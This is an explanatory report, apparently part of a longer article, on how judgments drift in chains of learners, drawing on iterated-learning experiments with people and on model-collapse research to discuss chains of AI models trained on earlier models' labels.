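A chain might also mix labelers from different developers, or successive models with different pretraining. Navarro and colleagues found that learners with stronger priors have more influence on where a mixed chain settles. In their main simulation, each learner saw ten sentences, some of which followed a grammatical rule. Half of the learners expected 67% of sentences to follow the rule, with a prior worth three sentences of evidence. The other half expected 9%, with a prior worth eleven. The chain settled at 27%,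 below the average expectation of 38%.

The pooling formula for a rate explains this figure. The prior's share of the pooled examples, k / (n + k), is 3/13, or 23%, for the learners with weak priors and 11/21, or 52%, for those with strong priors. Weighting the two expectations accordingly gives

(0.23 × 67% + 0.52 × 9%) / (0.23 + 0.52) = 27%

A small minority of learners with a strong prior can pull a whole chain toward it. When 95% of the learners had a flat prior and 5% had a prior worth 101 examples that strongly favored the rule, nearly 80% of responses followed the rule, although the population's average expectation was about 52%. With maximizing learners, the same 5% produced almost complete adoption. The end state of a mixed chain may therefore match no labeler's prior, and a developer who tested most of the models in the chain could miss the few that determined the outcome.

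Ferdinand and Zuidema did not find this distortion in sampling learners when they gave the members of each generation different priors and pooled the data those members produced. The chain settled at the plain average of what each kind of learner would have reached separately.

### Batches that grow

In a chain with fixed batches, every generation carries the same risk of losing the seed rule, so it will eventually lose it. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, asked how fast the batches would have to grow to preserve it forever. For a finite list of rules they proved that logarithmic growth is enough. Every later learner holds the seed rule with probability at least 1 − ε if learner t sees

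n = (4 / D²) × ln(R × t / (ε × p))

labels. Here R is the number of rules and p is the prior probability of the seed rule. D measures how easily labels distinguish the seed rule from its closest rival, from 0 if they never can to 1 if a single label always does.

For the strict rule in the two-rule example, D² is about 0.48. Keeping that rule indefinitely with 95% probability takes about 38 labels in the first generation, 57 in the tenth, 76 in the hundredth and 95 in the thousandth. The number of labels can grow this slowly because the chance of a jump to the other rule falls exponentially as labels are added, so the total risk over infinitely many generations stays below 5%.

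Preserving a numerical judgment requires the batches of labels to grow much faster. If a learner's prior is worth k labels and each learner sees n labels, each generation loses roughly k/n of the remaining deviation from the prior mean. Part of the deviation survives forever only if the sum of these fractions stays finite. Batches that grow in proportion to the generation number (1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and so on) narrowly fail this condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Slightly faster growth meets it. Chazelle and Wang proved that nearly linear growth suffices when hypotheses and noise are bell-shaped. They also found that roughly logarithmic growth is enough if learners pick their teachers at random instead of always learning from their immediate predecessor.

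Doubling the batch every generation would be simple, since AI labels are cheap. Suppose the readers marked 90% of dose replies unacceptable, the prior mean is 30%, the prior is worth 100 labels, and the first batch has 1,000. With doubling, the expected share marked unacceptable would never fall below 79%. With constant batches, the gap between that share and the prior mean would halve about every seven generations.

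Those figures assume that the labelers' only error is the pull of the prior. If each generation's estimate is also off by about 1/√n, always in the same direction, the errors accumulate faster. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that, in such a case, the final estimate stays close to the truth if n grows somewhat faster than the square of the generation number, but not if it grows at a rate between the first and second power.

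### Input from outside the chain

Larger batches only slow the loss of the readers' original judgments. Information from outside the chain can change where the chain ends up. One source of such information is the stream of replies to be labeled. The earlier theory treats this stream as uninformative, so in that theory a learner that sees a reply without a label learns nothing about which rule is right.

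Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, drop this assumption. A language may carry expectations about what there is to talk about, so that merely seeing the objects makes some languages more plausible than others. If each learner sees a representative sample of objects, the chain approximately converges to

π(h) = Σ_x P(h | x) × Q(x)

where x is a set of objects and Q(x) is the probability that the world presents it. This is the average posterior after seeing the objects but none of the words. The prior still matters, but the world contributes new evidence in every generation.

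One experiment tested the idea with chains of 20 people who learned and passed on names for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. One version had a large gap between the smaller and larger sizes, and another had one between the darker and lighter shades. In both, the final vocabularies mostly divided the squares at the gap. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, their match was about 0.7 with the division at the gap and less than 0.1 with the other division. The evidence is only suggestive, because each version had just two chains. By analogy, if real replies about doses fell into two clusters, say hospital dosing and recreational use, successive labelers might keep drawing the line between them even if their prior favored a different line.

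The most direct outside input is human labels. Suppose that each generation sees n labels from its predecessor and m fresh labels from people, who mark a share y of dose replies unacceptable. The prior is worth k labels with mean μ, as before. If the previous generation's expected rate is a, the next generation's is

a′ = (n × a + m × y + k × μ) / (n + m + k)

In the long run the rate stops changing, so a′ = a. Multiplying out, the n × a on the right cancels against part of the left side, which leaves

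a = (k × μ + m × y) / (k + m)

The number of inherited labels has dropped out. On average the chain ends where a learner would if it had seen only the m fresh labels and nothing from earlier models. With 1,000 inherited labels, a prior worth 100, a prior mean of 30% and people who mark 90% unacceptable, the results are:

| Fresh human labels per generation | Long-run rate | Half-life of the starting gap |
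|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | about 7 generations |
| 10 | 35% | about 7 generations |
| 100 | 60% | about 4 generations |
| 900 | 84% | 1 generation |

A developer should therefore compare the number of human labels with the strength of the prior, not with the number of AI labels. A million inherited AI labels would leave the long-run rates unchanged, but with 100 fresh human labels per generation, the gap would take about 3,500 generations to halve. In practice, the influence of the seed labels would then last even without fresh human labels. Reusing the original readers' labels in every generation has the same effect on the average as collecting new ones, with y as the share those readers marked unacceptable.

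*Lost in Retraining*, a 2025 preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi that *Physical Review Letters* published in 2026, studies model collapse, in which a model trained on its own output loses variety until it can produce only a few possibilities. The paper covers exponential families, which are distributions that a few averages fully describe, including the yes-or-no rate. Learners that only fit the data behave like the copiers above, and their chains collapse. Adding a single outside data point to each round of retraining can prevent this, even when the model's own data outnumber it without limit.

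That surprised them because in ordinary statistics one extra point has no effect on a very large sample. In a chain, however, the inherited data don't move the results in any direction on average, so even a tiny steady influence eventually determines where the chain settles. A prior can stabilize the chain in the same way. They conclude that fitting the data alone amplifies biases in the starting data, while adding a prior brings out the learner's built-in biases.

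Preventing collapse does not ensure that the chain preserves what people said. For a yes-or-no rate, the long-run distribution that Jangjoo and colleagues derive has the same average as the formula above, (k × μ + m × y) / (k + m). With a prior worth 100 labels and one human label per generation, the chain in the example would average 30.6% in the long run, almost the same as with no human labels. With no prior, the average would match the human rate of 90%, but a single chain would vary around it with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. A hundred human labels per generation would reduce that to about 2 points.

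In the preprint, the benefit of outside data depends on the model, the prior and the source of that data. King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), claims more broadly that one outside point is enough "in all cases". In one of the preprint's examples, which uses counts instead of yes-or-no labels, a prior alone did not prevent collapse but outside data did. The researchers found similar behavior in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of network, and hope to test larger and more complex models next.

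## Laboratory chains in which people learn rules, categories and frequencies

The convergence proof concerns learners whose prior is explicitly specified. People's priors can't be specified this way, so psychologists tested the theorem on tasks where other evidence already showed what people tend to expect. They started chains from different material and checked whether the chains converged. When chains converge, their starting material no longer affects the results. The distribution they converge on also matters, because chains of maximizing learners can converge on one that exaggerates the prior.

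Human chains might not have converged. Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) note in *The Wisdom of Individuals* that the material could instead have broken down into noise, switched unpredictably between a few solutions, or settled on a compromise between the starting material and what people expect.

### Learning how one quantity depends on another

Two years earlier, the same three psychologists had tried the method on relations between two quantities, such as a car's speed and its stopping distance. On each trial, a student saw the width of a blue bar, set a red bar to the height they thought went with it, and then saw a yellow bar with the correct height. After 50 trials, the student set heights for 50 widths, half of them new, without feedback. Those answers became the correct answers for the next student, but no student knew their answers would be used this way.

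The 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started from a rising straight line (the wider the blue bar, the taller the red one), eight from a falling line, eight from a U-shaped curve and eight from random pairings. Earlier experiments had shown that people's first guesses tend to follow a rising line, and that a rising line takes the least training to learn.

Of the 32 chains, 28 ended on a rising line, and most of these reached it within a few generations. Eight had started there, so a fairer count is 20 of the 24 chains that started elsewhere. Three chains ended on a falling line and one never settled. The psychologists' 2009 summary, that chains from every starting point reliably converged to the rising line, omits these four.

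The exceptions are consistent with the theorem. If people's prior gives falling lines some weight, a few chains should be producing one at any given time. But fifty points make a falling line easy to recognize, so a chain can also keep one for several generations because each learner learns it well. All eight chains that started from a falling line transmitted it at least once, and two ended on it. Nine generations are too few to tell whether three chains in 32 is the long-run share or still reflects the starting points.

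### Learning categories

Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used a task with a short list of possible answers. Participants learned about species of amoeba whose nucleus was round or square, black or white, and large or small, which allows eight different amoebae. Each species consisted of four of these, so there were 70 possible species, which fall into six types. In a well-known 1961 experiment, people found Type I easiest to learn, then Type II, then Types III to V, and Type VI hardest.

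| Type | What defines the category | Estimated prior (two examples) | Estimated prior (three examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature, such as a black nucleus | 69% | 65% |
| II | A combination of two features | 14% | 20% |
| III, IV and V | One feature, with an exception | 14% | 11% |
| VI | No two members share more than one feature | 4% | 4% |

On each trial, a participant saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 species that contained both. A computer then drew two members of the chosen species to show the same participant on that chain's next trial, so one person supplied all ten generations of a chain. Each participant worked through six chains at once, one starting from each type, mixed with control trials that didn't depend on earlier answers. In a second experiment, participants saw three members, which left five species to choose from.

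With two examples, chains from all six starting points converged, and little changed after the second or third round. With three examples, they had still not converged after ten rounds. The theorem predicts this slowdown, and the estimated priors in the two experiments are similar.

The choice probabilities of a sampling learner show why one extra example matters so much, for example in a chain that starts from Type VI. Any two members of a Type VI species share one feature, so they also belong to a Type I species. Under the estimated prior, a learner who sees two members picks that Type I species 61% of the time and stays with Type VI only 10% of the time. Three members of a Type VI species have no feature that all of them share, so no Type I species contains them. A learner who sees three members stays with Type VI 72% of the time and otherwise moves to Type V or, rarely, Type IV. The chain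 can reach Type I only through one of those two types. In the experiment, Type V did become more common in these chains before Type I took over.

Griffiths and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 or higher between their Bayesian model and people's choices. Part of that agreement results from estimating the prior from the same choices, although they did not tune the prior to fit the changes from round to round. They excluded 48 of the 117 people in the first experiment and 9 of the 73 in the second, whom their analysis classified as probably answering at random.

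The 1961 ranking is a more independent check, and people's choices mostly agree with it, except on Type VI. There are only two Type VI species, compared with 56 of Types III to V, so the estimated prior makes each Type VI species about eight times as probable as the average species of those three types. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the display was responsible. The 1961 participants had to remember examples, while these participants saw every candidate and could see how symmetrical a Type VI species is. If so, the prior that a chain reveals is specific to the task people are doing and its format.

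### Learning how often a word is used

In an experiment from *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009), testing people one at a time gave almost no indication of how a chain would develop. Reali and Griffiths showed 30 students six unfamiliar objects, ten times each. Every object had two made-up names, which appeared in proportions ranging from 0:10 to 5:5. The students then named each object ten times by choosing between its two names.

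| Times the rarer name appeared in training (out of 10) | Average times students chose it (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 |

The averages suggest that people reproduce the proportions they see. Students who each picked one name and stuck to it could produce similar averages, but only 6 of the 30 did so for every object.

Reali and Griffiths then ran the same task in ten chains of five students, in which each student's choices set the proportions for the next. By the fourth generation, every student used only one name for each object. So even if a developer tests one AI labeler and finds that it reproduces its training proportions almost exactly, those proportions could still disappear a few generations later.

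The students had no disagreement left after four generations, which suggests that they were not merely copying frequencies. Chains of pure copiers also end with a single variant, without any prior, but more slowly. With ten observations per generation, they would still have about two-thirds of their disagreement after four generations.

Reali and Griffiths fitted a sampling learner to the data and estimated a U-shaped prior, under which one name is likely to be used nearly always. This learner fitted better than a maximizing one. But the estimated prior carries only about as much weight as a twentieth of one observation, and a learner with so weak a prior would still keep nearly half of the disagreement after four generations. People probably did something more decisive than sampling from a posterior, such as settling on one name for an object and repeating it.

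The fitted prior also implies that these chains had become regular long before their starting proportions stopped mattering. The prior favors neither name, so in the long run each name should dominate in half of the chains, however they began. By the pooling formula for a rate, however, a name's average share would take more than 130 generations to move halfway toward 50%, so a name that began with one use in ten would still fail to dominate in most chains. In a labeling chain, the equivalent would be labels that become all-or-nothing within a few generations, usually matching the original majority.

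To check that the procedure didn't create regularity, Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains of five people with coin flips. An experimenter secretly switched between an ordinary quarter, a two-headed one and a two-tailed one to produce nine heads and one tail, or the reverse. Each participant watched ten flips and predicted ten more, and those predictions set the proportions of heads and tails that the next participant saw. Nine of the ten chains moved back toward an even split. The fitted prior had about as much weight as nine flips, enough to remove roughly half of the remaining imbalance in each generation.

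In the tenth chain, the first participant predicted ten tails after seeing nine tails and a head, and the later participants also made extreme predictions. They may well have suspected a trick coin. A prior that gave 5% of its weight to lopsided coins and the rest to nearly fair ones fitted the data significantly better than a prior with a single peak at fairness. People can hold two quite different expectations, and an unusual start can make a chain follow the less common one.

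### Estimating everyday quantities

For some quantities, researchers can compare people's expectations with real-world values. Lewandowsky and colleagues asked questions such as how long a 39-year-old man will live. If the participant answered 80, a later question gave an age drawn at random between 0 and 80, and so on for 20 questions. The 35 participants did this for eight quantities in mixed order, including movie earnings, the length of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and baking times for cakes. Each chain started from one of five values, which for life spans were ages from 18 to 96.

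Answers from the different starting values stopped differing detectably within one to four questions. Convergence should be fast here because a single number is weak evidence. For example, an age of 39 rules out only life spans shorter than 39 years. But each starting value had only about seven people, and the statistical test was strict, so it could have missed moderate differences.

The psychologists compared the last ten answers in each chain with real statistics for six of the quantities. People's answers followed the general shape of the real distributions, although people misjudged the spread for pharaohs and movie earnings. A sampling model with no adjustable parameters, given the real distributions and the same questions, accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation across the six quantities.

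In this experiment, the same people moved toward different distributions for different quantities in the same session. Fatigue wouldn't explain that, whereas in earlier experiments tired participants might simply have drifted toward whatever was easiest.

The experiment also separated two theories that were hard to tell apart with ordinary tests. Under the rival account, people remember just a couple of cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answer with the smallest one that is still possible. In a chain, such a person would soon give the same answer to every question. But for movie earnings, the answers of 34 of the 35 participants still tended to rise with the figure in the question.

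Because people's expectations were roughly right, a chain that started from an unrepresentative value soon produced realistic answers. Labelers with an accurate prior could likewise correct careless seed labels as their judgments drift toward that prior, but they would lose unusual but correct seed labels just as quickly.

Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe the prior separately from the way people choose an answer. Someone with a wider prior who favored the most probable answers might respond much like someone with an accurate prior who samples. The results show that people behave as if they combined the correct prior with sampling. That is enough to predict a chain on the same task, but not what happens when the amount of data changes, because the long-run result then depends on whether learners sample or maximize.

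*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* (Xu, Dowman and Griffiths, 2013) reports a later experiment that compared invented color vocabularies with those of the world's languages. Participants learned a few examples from an invented system of color words and then classified other colors. Over the generations, the invented vocabularies came to resemble real ones. However, the participants already spoke a language with color words, so their prior may come as much from that language as from human color vision.

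### Filtering what the next learner sees

In all of these experiments, anything a learner produced could reach the next learner. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, added a selection step between generations. Their volunteers learned made-up words for pictures of moving shapes. The 27 pictures combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of motion, and each had a random word in the starting language. Each volunteer learned the words for some of the pictures and then named all of them, and a subset of those names went to the next volunteer. National Geographic's *Language evolution witnessed in lab experiments* reports 80 volunteers, enough for eight chains of ten.

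In the first experiment, the researchers passed the words on unfiltered. The languages became easier to learn largely because they lost words, until one word covered many pictures. In the second, as Carr et al. (2017) explain, the researchers removed duplicates so that each word in a volunteer's training material referred to only one picture. The languages again became easier to learn, but this time because their words came to be made of reusable parts.

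*Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) shows one of these chains. By the tenth generation, words for black shapes began with "ne" and words for blue ones with "la". The middle of the word was "ho" for a circle and "ki" for a triangle, and the ending was "plo" for bouncing and "pilu" for looping. A blue circle moving in loops was therefore "lahopilu".

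The volunteers in the two experiments presumably had much the same biases, so those biases alone cannot explain the different outcomes. The filter ruled out the simplest languages, and the chains moved to the easiest kind that could pass it. The filter did not protect the original words. A developer might similarly discard any batch of AI labels that marked every reply acceptable. Later labelers would then still separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones, but not necessarily in the same way as the human readers.

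### One person standing in for several generations

The category and everyday-quantity experiments used one person for each whole chain, so they needed far fewer participants. The proof holds whether ten people with the same prior take one turn each or one person takes ten turns. However, real people's priors differ, and Smith notes that most experiments assume they are the same.

In *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, Ferdinand and Perfors (2020) directly compared chains that stay with one person and chains that pass between people. People learned which of two names went with each of ten seashells, shaded from dark to light, and then named all ten shells themselves. The names were random at first. In 90 of the chains, one person kept learning from their own previous answers for up to eight rounds. In the other 45, each round had a new person. A chain stopped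 when it produced the same set of names twice in a row.

The simplest useful system splits the shells once, into darker and lighter. Among the chains that stopped within eight rounds, 34 of the 40 many-person chains ended on a single split, compared with 44 of the 79 one-person chains. The rest of the one-person chains had two or more splits. A second experiment with blue and purple shells gave a similar result, with 36 of 42 many-person chains and 49 of 74 one-person chains ending on a single split.

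Ferdinand and Perfors explain the gap by differences between people. Nearly everyone can pick up a simple system, but a complicated one survives only if each new person finds it natural. They point out that a person in a one-person chain may also remember earlier rounds, improve with practice or get tired, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. A reinitialized chain of models falls between the two designs, because each model has the same prior as the last but no memory of earlier rounds. A chain of models from different developers is closer to the design with many people.

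In a 2008 extension of the category experiment, chains of different people behaved much like one-person chains. Ferdinand and Perfors suggest that the amoeba task hid the difference between the two kinds of chain. Participants chose from a displayed list, so nobody failed to think of a possibility, and a computer generated the next examples, so labeling errors could not simplify the category.

### Expectation or memory

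A chain may drift toward a rising line because people expect rising lines, or because they forget some of what they saw and fill the gaps with the easiest guess. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* raises this possibility for the bar experiment and calls for work to separate what is easy to store from what people guess when memory fails. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, showed that memory can produce structure even when people have no rule to infer. Their participants only had to recall a set of sequences, one at a time, and over the generations the sets developed statistical patterns like those of language.

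Because a prior includes memory limits, limited memory and an expectation about how names work predict the same chain as long as the task stays the same. Their predictions differ when the task gets easier. Reali and Griffiths suggest that if a preference for regular naming comes from limited memory, it should be stronger in tasks that demand more of memory. More study time should then slow the drift, but it would have less effect on a drift caused by an expectation about how names work.

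These experiments are a poor guide to how fast chains of AI labelers would drift, because the learners worked from small samples: one number, two or three amoebae, ten namings or fifty bars. An AI labeler may train on thousands of relevant examples.

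## Laboratory chains in which people pass on judgments

A label is a judgment, so the human experiments closest to AI labeling are those in which people pass on evaluations, such as how dangerous a chemical is or whether an action is forbidden. These experiments are harder to interpret than those on names and categories, because someone who passes on a judgment may misremember it, leave part of it out or wish it were different, and any of these can shift the judgments in a chain in the same direction.

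### Passing on a warning

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people talk about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was in dispute. The first person in each of 15 chains read six press articles and then discussed triclosan with a second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers transcribed the conversations and tracked the facts separately from the tone, which they measured as the percentage of statements taking a side that were negative.

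Most of the facts disappeared. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. The chains also diverged in content. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's first conversation was missing from another's, and this rose to 87% by the tenth position. The discussion in one chain came to focus on breast-feeding, and in another on Greenpeace protests.

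The tone lasted better than the facts, but it became more negative. By the researchers' fitted curves, the tenth speaker made 24% as many negative statements as the first and 11% as many positive ones, so the ratio of negative to positive roughly doubled. More worried people tended to drop reassuring statements and emphasize alarming ones, and less worried people did the opposite. This correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers used the worry that people reported after the conversations, which could have changed how worried they were.

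Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, avoided that problem by asking about people's concern first. Their participants read articles about triclosan and wrote a message to inform someone else, which makes a chain of a single step. Those who had been more concerned at the outset wrote more negative messages (a correlation of 0.29). On average, though, the tone hardly changed. Of the statements that took a side, 80% were negative in the articles and 77% in the messages of the control group. (The other participants went through a stressful task first, and their figure was 73%.)

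The growing negativity in the 2015 chains may therefore reflect the participants' initial concern more than a general human preference for bad news. Their concern averaged about 0.65 at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 in the later experiment. The comparison is rough, because participants answered questions about chemicals in food and cosmetics in the earlier experiment and about triclosan in the later one.

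Moussaïd and colleagues also simulated longer chains. Each simulated listener moves part of the way toward the message:

new view = old view + s × (tone − old view)

Views run from 0 (not worried) to 1 (extremely worried). The researchers estimated s, the listener's openness to influence, at 0.45 for their participants. The listener then becomes the speaker and tends to add statements that match the new view and drop those that don't.

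Suppose that s is 0.5, everyone starts at 0.6, and the first message is evenly balanced. The first listener moves to 0.55, which is barely on the worried side. When this listener passes the message on, they are therefore slightly more likely to add a negative statement than to remove one, and to remove a positive statement than to add one. Later speakers do the same, so negative statements accumulate until hardly any positive ones are left, and listeners end up at about 0.8. If the first message is less than 40% negative, the message usually becomes almost entirely positive instead.

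A chain of sampling learners with a prior mean of 60% would settle at 60% on average. The simulated chain overshoots because a slightly worried speaker keeps making the message more negative, however negative it already is. The researchers chose this editing rule for simplicity. The simulation matched the range of tones at the tenth position, but that is weak support for its prediction that nearly every message becomes strongly positive or strongly negative after 50 retellings.

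*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* reports that people retelling stories in chains of three preserved how surprising a story was, even independently of its facts. A label such as "unacceptable" has a tone but no facts, so the next learner can check the tone only against the labelled reply.

### Stereotypes of invented beings

In *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution* (2014), Martin, Hutchison and colleagues describe 24 chains of seven students who learned about the personalities of aliens. The 27 aliens combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of movement. At the start, each alien had six traits drawn at random from a list of 48, such as "arrogant" or "tidy". Each student studied 13 of the aliens and then chose six traits for each of the 27. The next student studied 13 aliens with the traits the previous student had chosen. The students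 didn't know they were part of a chain.

| | First student | Seventh student |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the previous set of traits | 15% | 46% |
| Match with the original traits | 15% | 13% |
| Different traits in use | 39 | 22 |

Random guessing would match about 12% of the original traits, so the chains had lost their starting material completely. Meanwhile, later students agreed more with the student just before them. A developer who checked only whether each AI labeler agreed with its predecessor could see the same rise in agreement while the human readers' judgments disappeared. The original traits were random, however, which made them unusually hard to learn. Human labels normally follow some pattern, so they should survive longer.

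The students agreed more because stereotypes had formed. In all 24 chains, aliens that shared two features had more traits in common than expected by chance. By the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful, and green ones were vulgar. Students could then guess the traits of aliens they had never studied.

Participants don't start such an experiment expecting blue aliens to be sensible. The students' prior seems to have favored some connection between looks and character, but no particular one, so accidents early in each chain could decide which looks became linked to which traits. The outcome may be more predictable when people already hold a stereotype. *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, a follow-up, presents evidence that gender stereotypes re-emerge in such chains. With AI labelers, a developer might likewise be able to predict that a complicated policy will become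 simpler, but not which simple policy will replace it.

### From "unsafe" to "forbidden"

Few chain experiments have studied moral or normative judgments. Some experiments test how well people remember moral stories rather than how they judge the conduct in them. The most direct evidence comes from *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025), which followed a judgment about what people are allowed to do.

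Participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Glerks and Hibbles. In one of five scenarios, they learned that purple berries were unsafe for Glerks because the berries were poisonous to them. They then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote what they would tell their child. Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, drawn at random, and wrote a new one. Each scenario's chains ran for four generations of about 90 people.

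Everyone also rated statements about the berries from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). The original text did not mention a ban on eating the berries or a punishment for it. Agreement that eating them was forbidden averaged 3.48 among people who read that text and 4.32 in the fourth generation. Average agreement that Glerks were punished for eating them rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

Partington and colleagues attribute the change to two small biases. Parents like to be brief, so "don't eat the purple berries, because they are poisonous" becomes "don't eat the purple berries". Children who hear only the instruction tend to take it as a rule. A version in which Glerks merely found the berries "icky" supports this account. People who received a bare instruction rated the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than did people who were also given a reason. They also seem to have supplied their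 own reason, because agreement that the berries were unsafe rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth.

In another version, the berries were dangerous only to Hibbles, but the share of messages that simply told Glerks not to eat them rose from 9% in the first generation to 44% by the fourth.

One set of chains started instead with the statement that Glerks were not allowed to eat purple berries, with no reason given. The "forbidden" rating fell by about 0.2 points per generation but was still 4.93 in the fourth. Chains that started from a danger, by contrast, became more prohibitive. People with a shared prior about what warnings mean would produce both trends, but four generations are too few to show whether the two sets of chains would reach the same rating. The participants were all adults in the United States judging imaginary creatures, and people might hold more firmly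 to moral views they already have.

AI labels usually lack reasons too. Suppose a human reader marks a reply unacceptable because it gives the wrong dose of a drug. A model trained on that mark without the reason could learn that wrong doses are unacceptable, or that any mention of a dose is. If it learns the broader rule, it will also mark replies with correct doses unacceptable, and the next model, trained on its labels, will have less evidence that the reader meant the narrower one.

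### Biased votes in a social network

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had to infer people's biases, but Hardy, Thompson and colleagues deliberately created one in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*. Their participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which color was more common. A correct answer earned 50 points. Some participants also received a point for every dot of one color, whatever they answered. This bonus gave them no reason to answer differently, but the researchers expected that hoping for dots of that color would make participants see more of them.

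Participants came in eight waves of eight. Some worked alone, while others first saw how many people in the previous wave had chosen each color. In the first experiment, the researchers arranged these votes so that people effectively saw the judgments of others who shared their bias.

People with a bonus color chose it 56.2% of the time when working alone and 61.8% of the time in networks. In comparison groups without a color bonus, the researchers secretly assigned each person a color, which people chose 52.6% of the time alone and 51.2% in networks. The bonus thus shifted choices by 3.6 percentage points among people working alone and by 10.6 points in networks. Seeing other people's votes also improved accuracy among people with a bonus color, from 60.8% to 64.6%.

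A single equation accounts for both effects. If k of the eight previous participants chose green, the probability that the next one does is

P(green) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α(k − 4) + γ + β))

where α is the weight of each vote, γ is the evidence in the picture, and β is the person's bias toward green. The votes carry both γ and β from one wave to the next. Good evidence and bias therefore build up together.

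An earlier version of the paper, *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (2022), estimates the bias of people working alone at 0.26 and the weight of a vote at 0.23. Shown a perfectly balanced picture, someone with that bias would choose the bonus color 56% of the time when working alone and 67% of the time after seeing six of eight votes for it. Over many waves, the average rate would settle at about 61%. The estimated bias of people in networks was higher, at 0.37, so the votes may not explain the whole increase.

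The equation assumes that people don't correct for the voters' bias. The simulated jurors who double-counted one another's evidence made much the same mistake. An AI labeler would make it too if it treated the labels of several models as independent when the models had all inherited the same bias.

### Changing which judgments people see

Hardy and colleagues reduced the amplification without changing anyone's bias. After each wave, they used the pattern of answers to estimate how biased each person was and how much evidence each picture contained. They didn't use the correct answers. They then gave every judgment a weight:

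weight = probability that an unbiased person would make this judgment / probability that this person would make it

Finally, they drew eight judgments at random for each person in the next wave, with higher-weighted judgments more likely to be drawn. The same judgment could be drawn more than once.

For a balanced picture, an unbiased person would choose green half the time, and someone with a bias of 0.26 would choose it 56% of the time. A green judgment from the biased person gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.56, or about 0.89, and a blue one gets 0.50 / 0.44, or about 1.15. If six people chose green and two chose blue, the next wave would see an average of 5.6 green votes instead of six. The correction is small, but it applies in every wave, so the bias has less chance to build up.

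| Share of judgments for the bonus color | Alone | In a network | In a network with resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Third experiment | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

In the second experiment, everyone in a network had the same bonus color. In the third, which had only two waves, the researchers passed on the judgments of the most biased people more often. Resampling removed most of the amplification in both experiments. It did not detectably reduce accuracy, which was 63.0% without resampling and 62.1% with it in the second experiment, and 59.4% without it and 59.9% with it in the third.

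The method needs a standard of unbiased judgment. In these experiments, as many people had a green bonus as a blue one, so the researchers could assume that the average bias across everyone was zero. Labelers built from the same starting model may all be biased in the same direction, in which case their average would be biased too. A developer would need an outside reference, such as a set of human labels on the same replies. Resampling also can't restore an opinion that nobody expressed, so if all eight judgments are green, every sample will be green.

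Human labels may not be fully independent of the models. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to AI systems' tendency to amplify biases and partly to how people perceive AI. Developers who want fresh human labels to anchor a chain should therefore collect them from people who haven't seen the models' answers.

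### Telling the causes apart

Three causes could produce drifts like these. People may fill gaps with what they already expect (the effect of a shared prior), pass on only part of what they believe (selective retelling), or lean toward a conclusion they would like to be true (motivated distortion).

Researchers can detect selective retelling by comparing what people believe with what they pass on. In the main berry experiment, people's agreement that the action was unsafe fell by only 0.07 points per generation, even though fewer and fewer messages explained the danger. A first-generation parent who writes only "don't eat the purple berries" has left out a reason they just read. The next person's prior then leads them to take the bare instruction as a rule. Brevity and expectation together had an effect that neither would have had alone.

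Motivated distortion is easiest to identify when researchers assign the motive at random, as with the color bonus. In *Cultural evolution of group identity*, Woźniak, Charbonneau and Knoblich (2026) told participants that they belonged to a "Green" or a "Blue" village and showed them figures such as "40% of people in your village are friendly". Participants passed each figure on by marking it on a scale. Along the chain, the figures shifted in favor of the participants' own village, although the groups had existed for only minutes. Membership must have caused the shift, but participants might have both wanted and expected their own village to be better. A wish and an expectation have the same effect on the chain, because both count toward β in the equation for the dot experiment.

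Of the three causes, a shared prior has the clearest counterpart in a model asked for a label, because the model gets a prior from pretraining and its instructions. Selective retelling has less scope, because the labeler normally has to label every reply it receives. Selection happens instead when the label format leaves out reasons or a filter keeps only confident answers. A labeler that writes critiques could still leave things out.

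A model earns no bonus for seeing green dots, but training might teach it to favor certain verdicts, or answers from its own model family. Developers could test for favoritism toward a model family much as psychologists do, by giving a labeler identical replies and randomly varying which model it is told wrote them. If the labels change with the stated author, the labeler is not judging the reply alone.

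## Language models learning from each other's examples in the prompt

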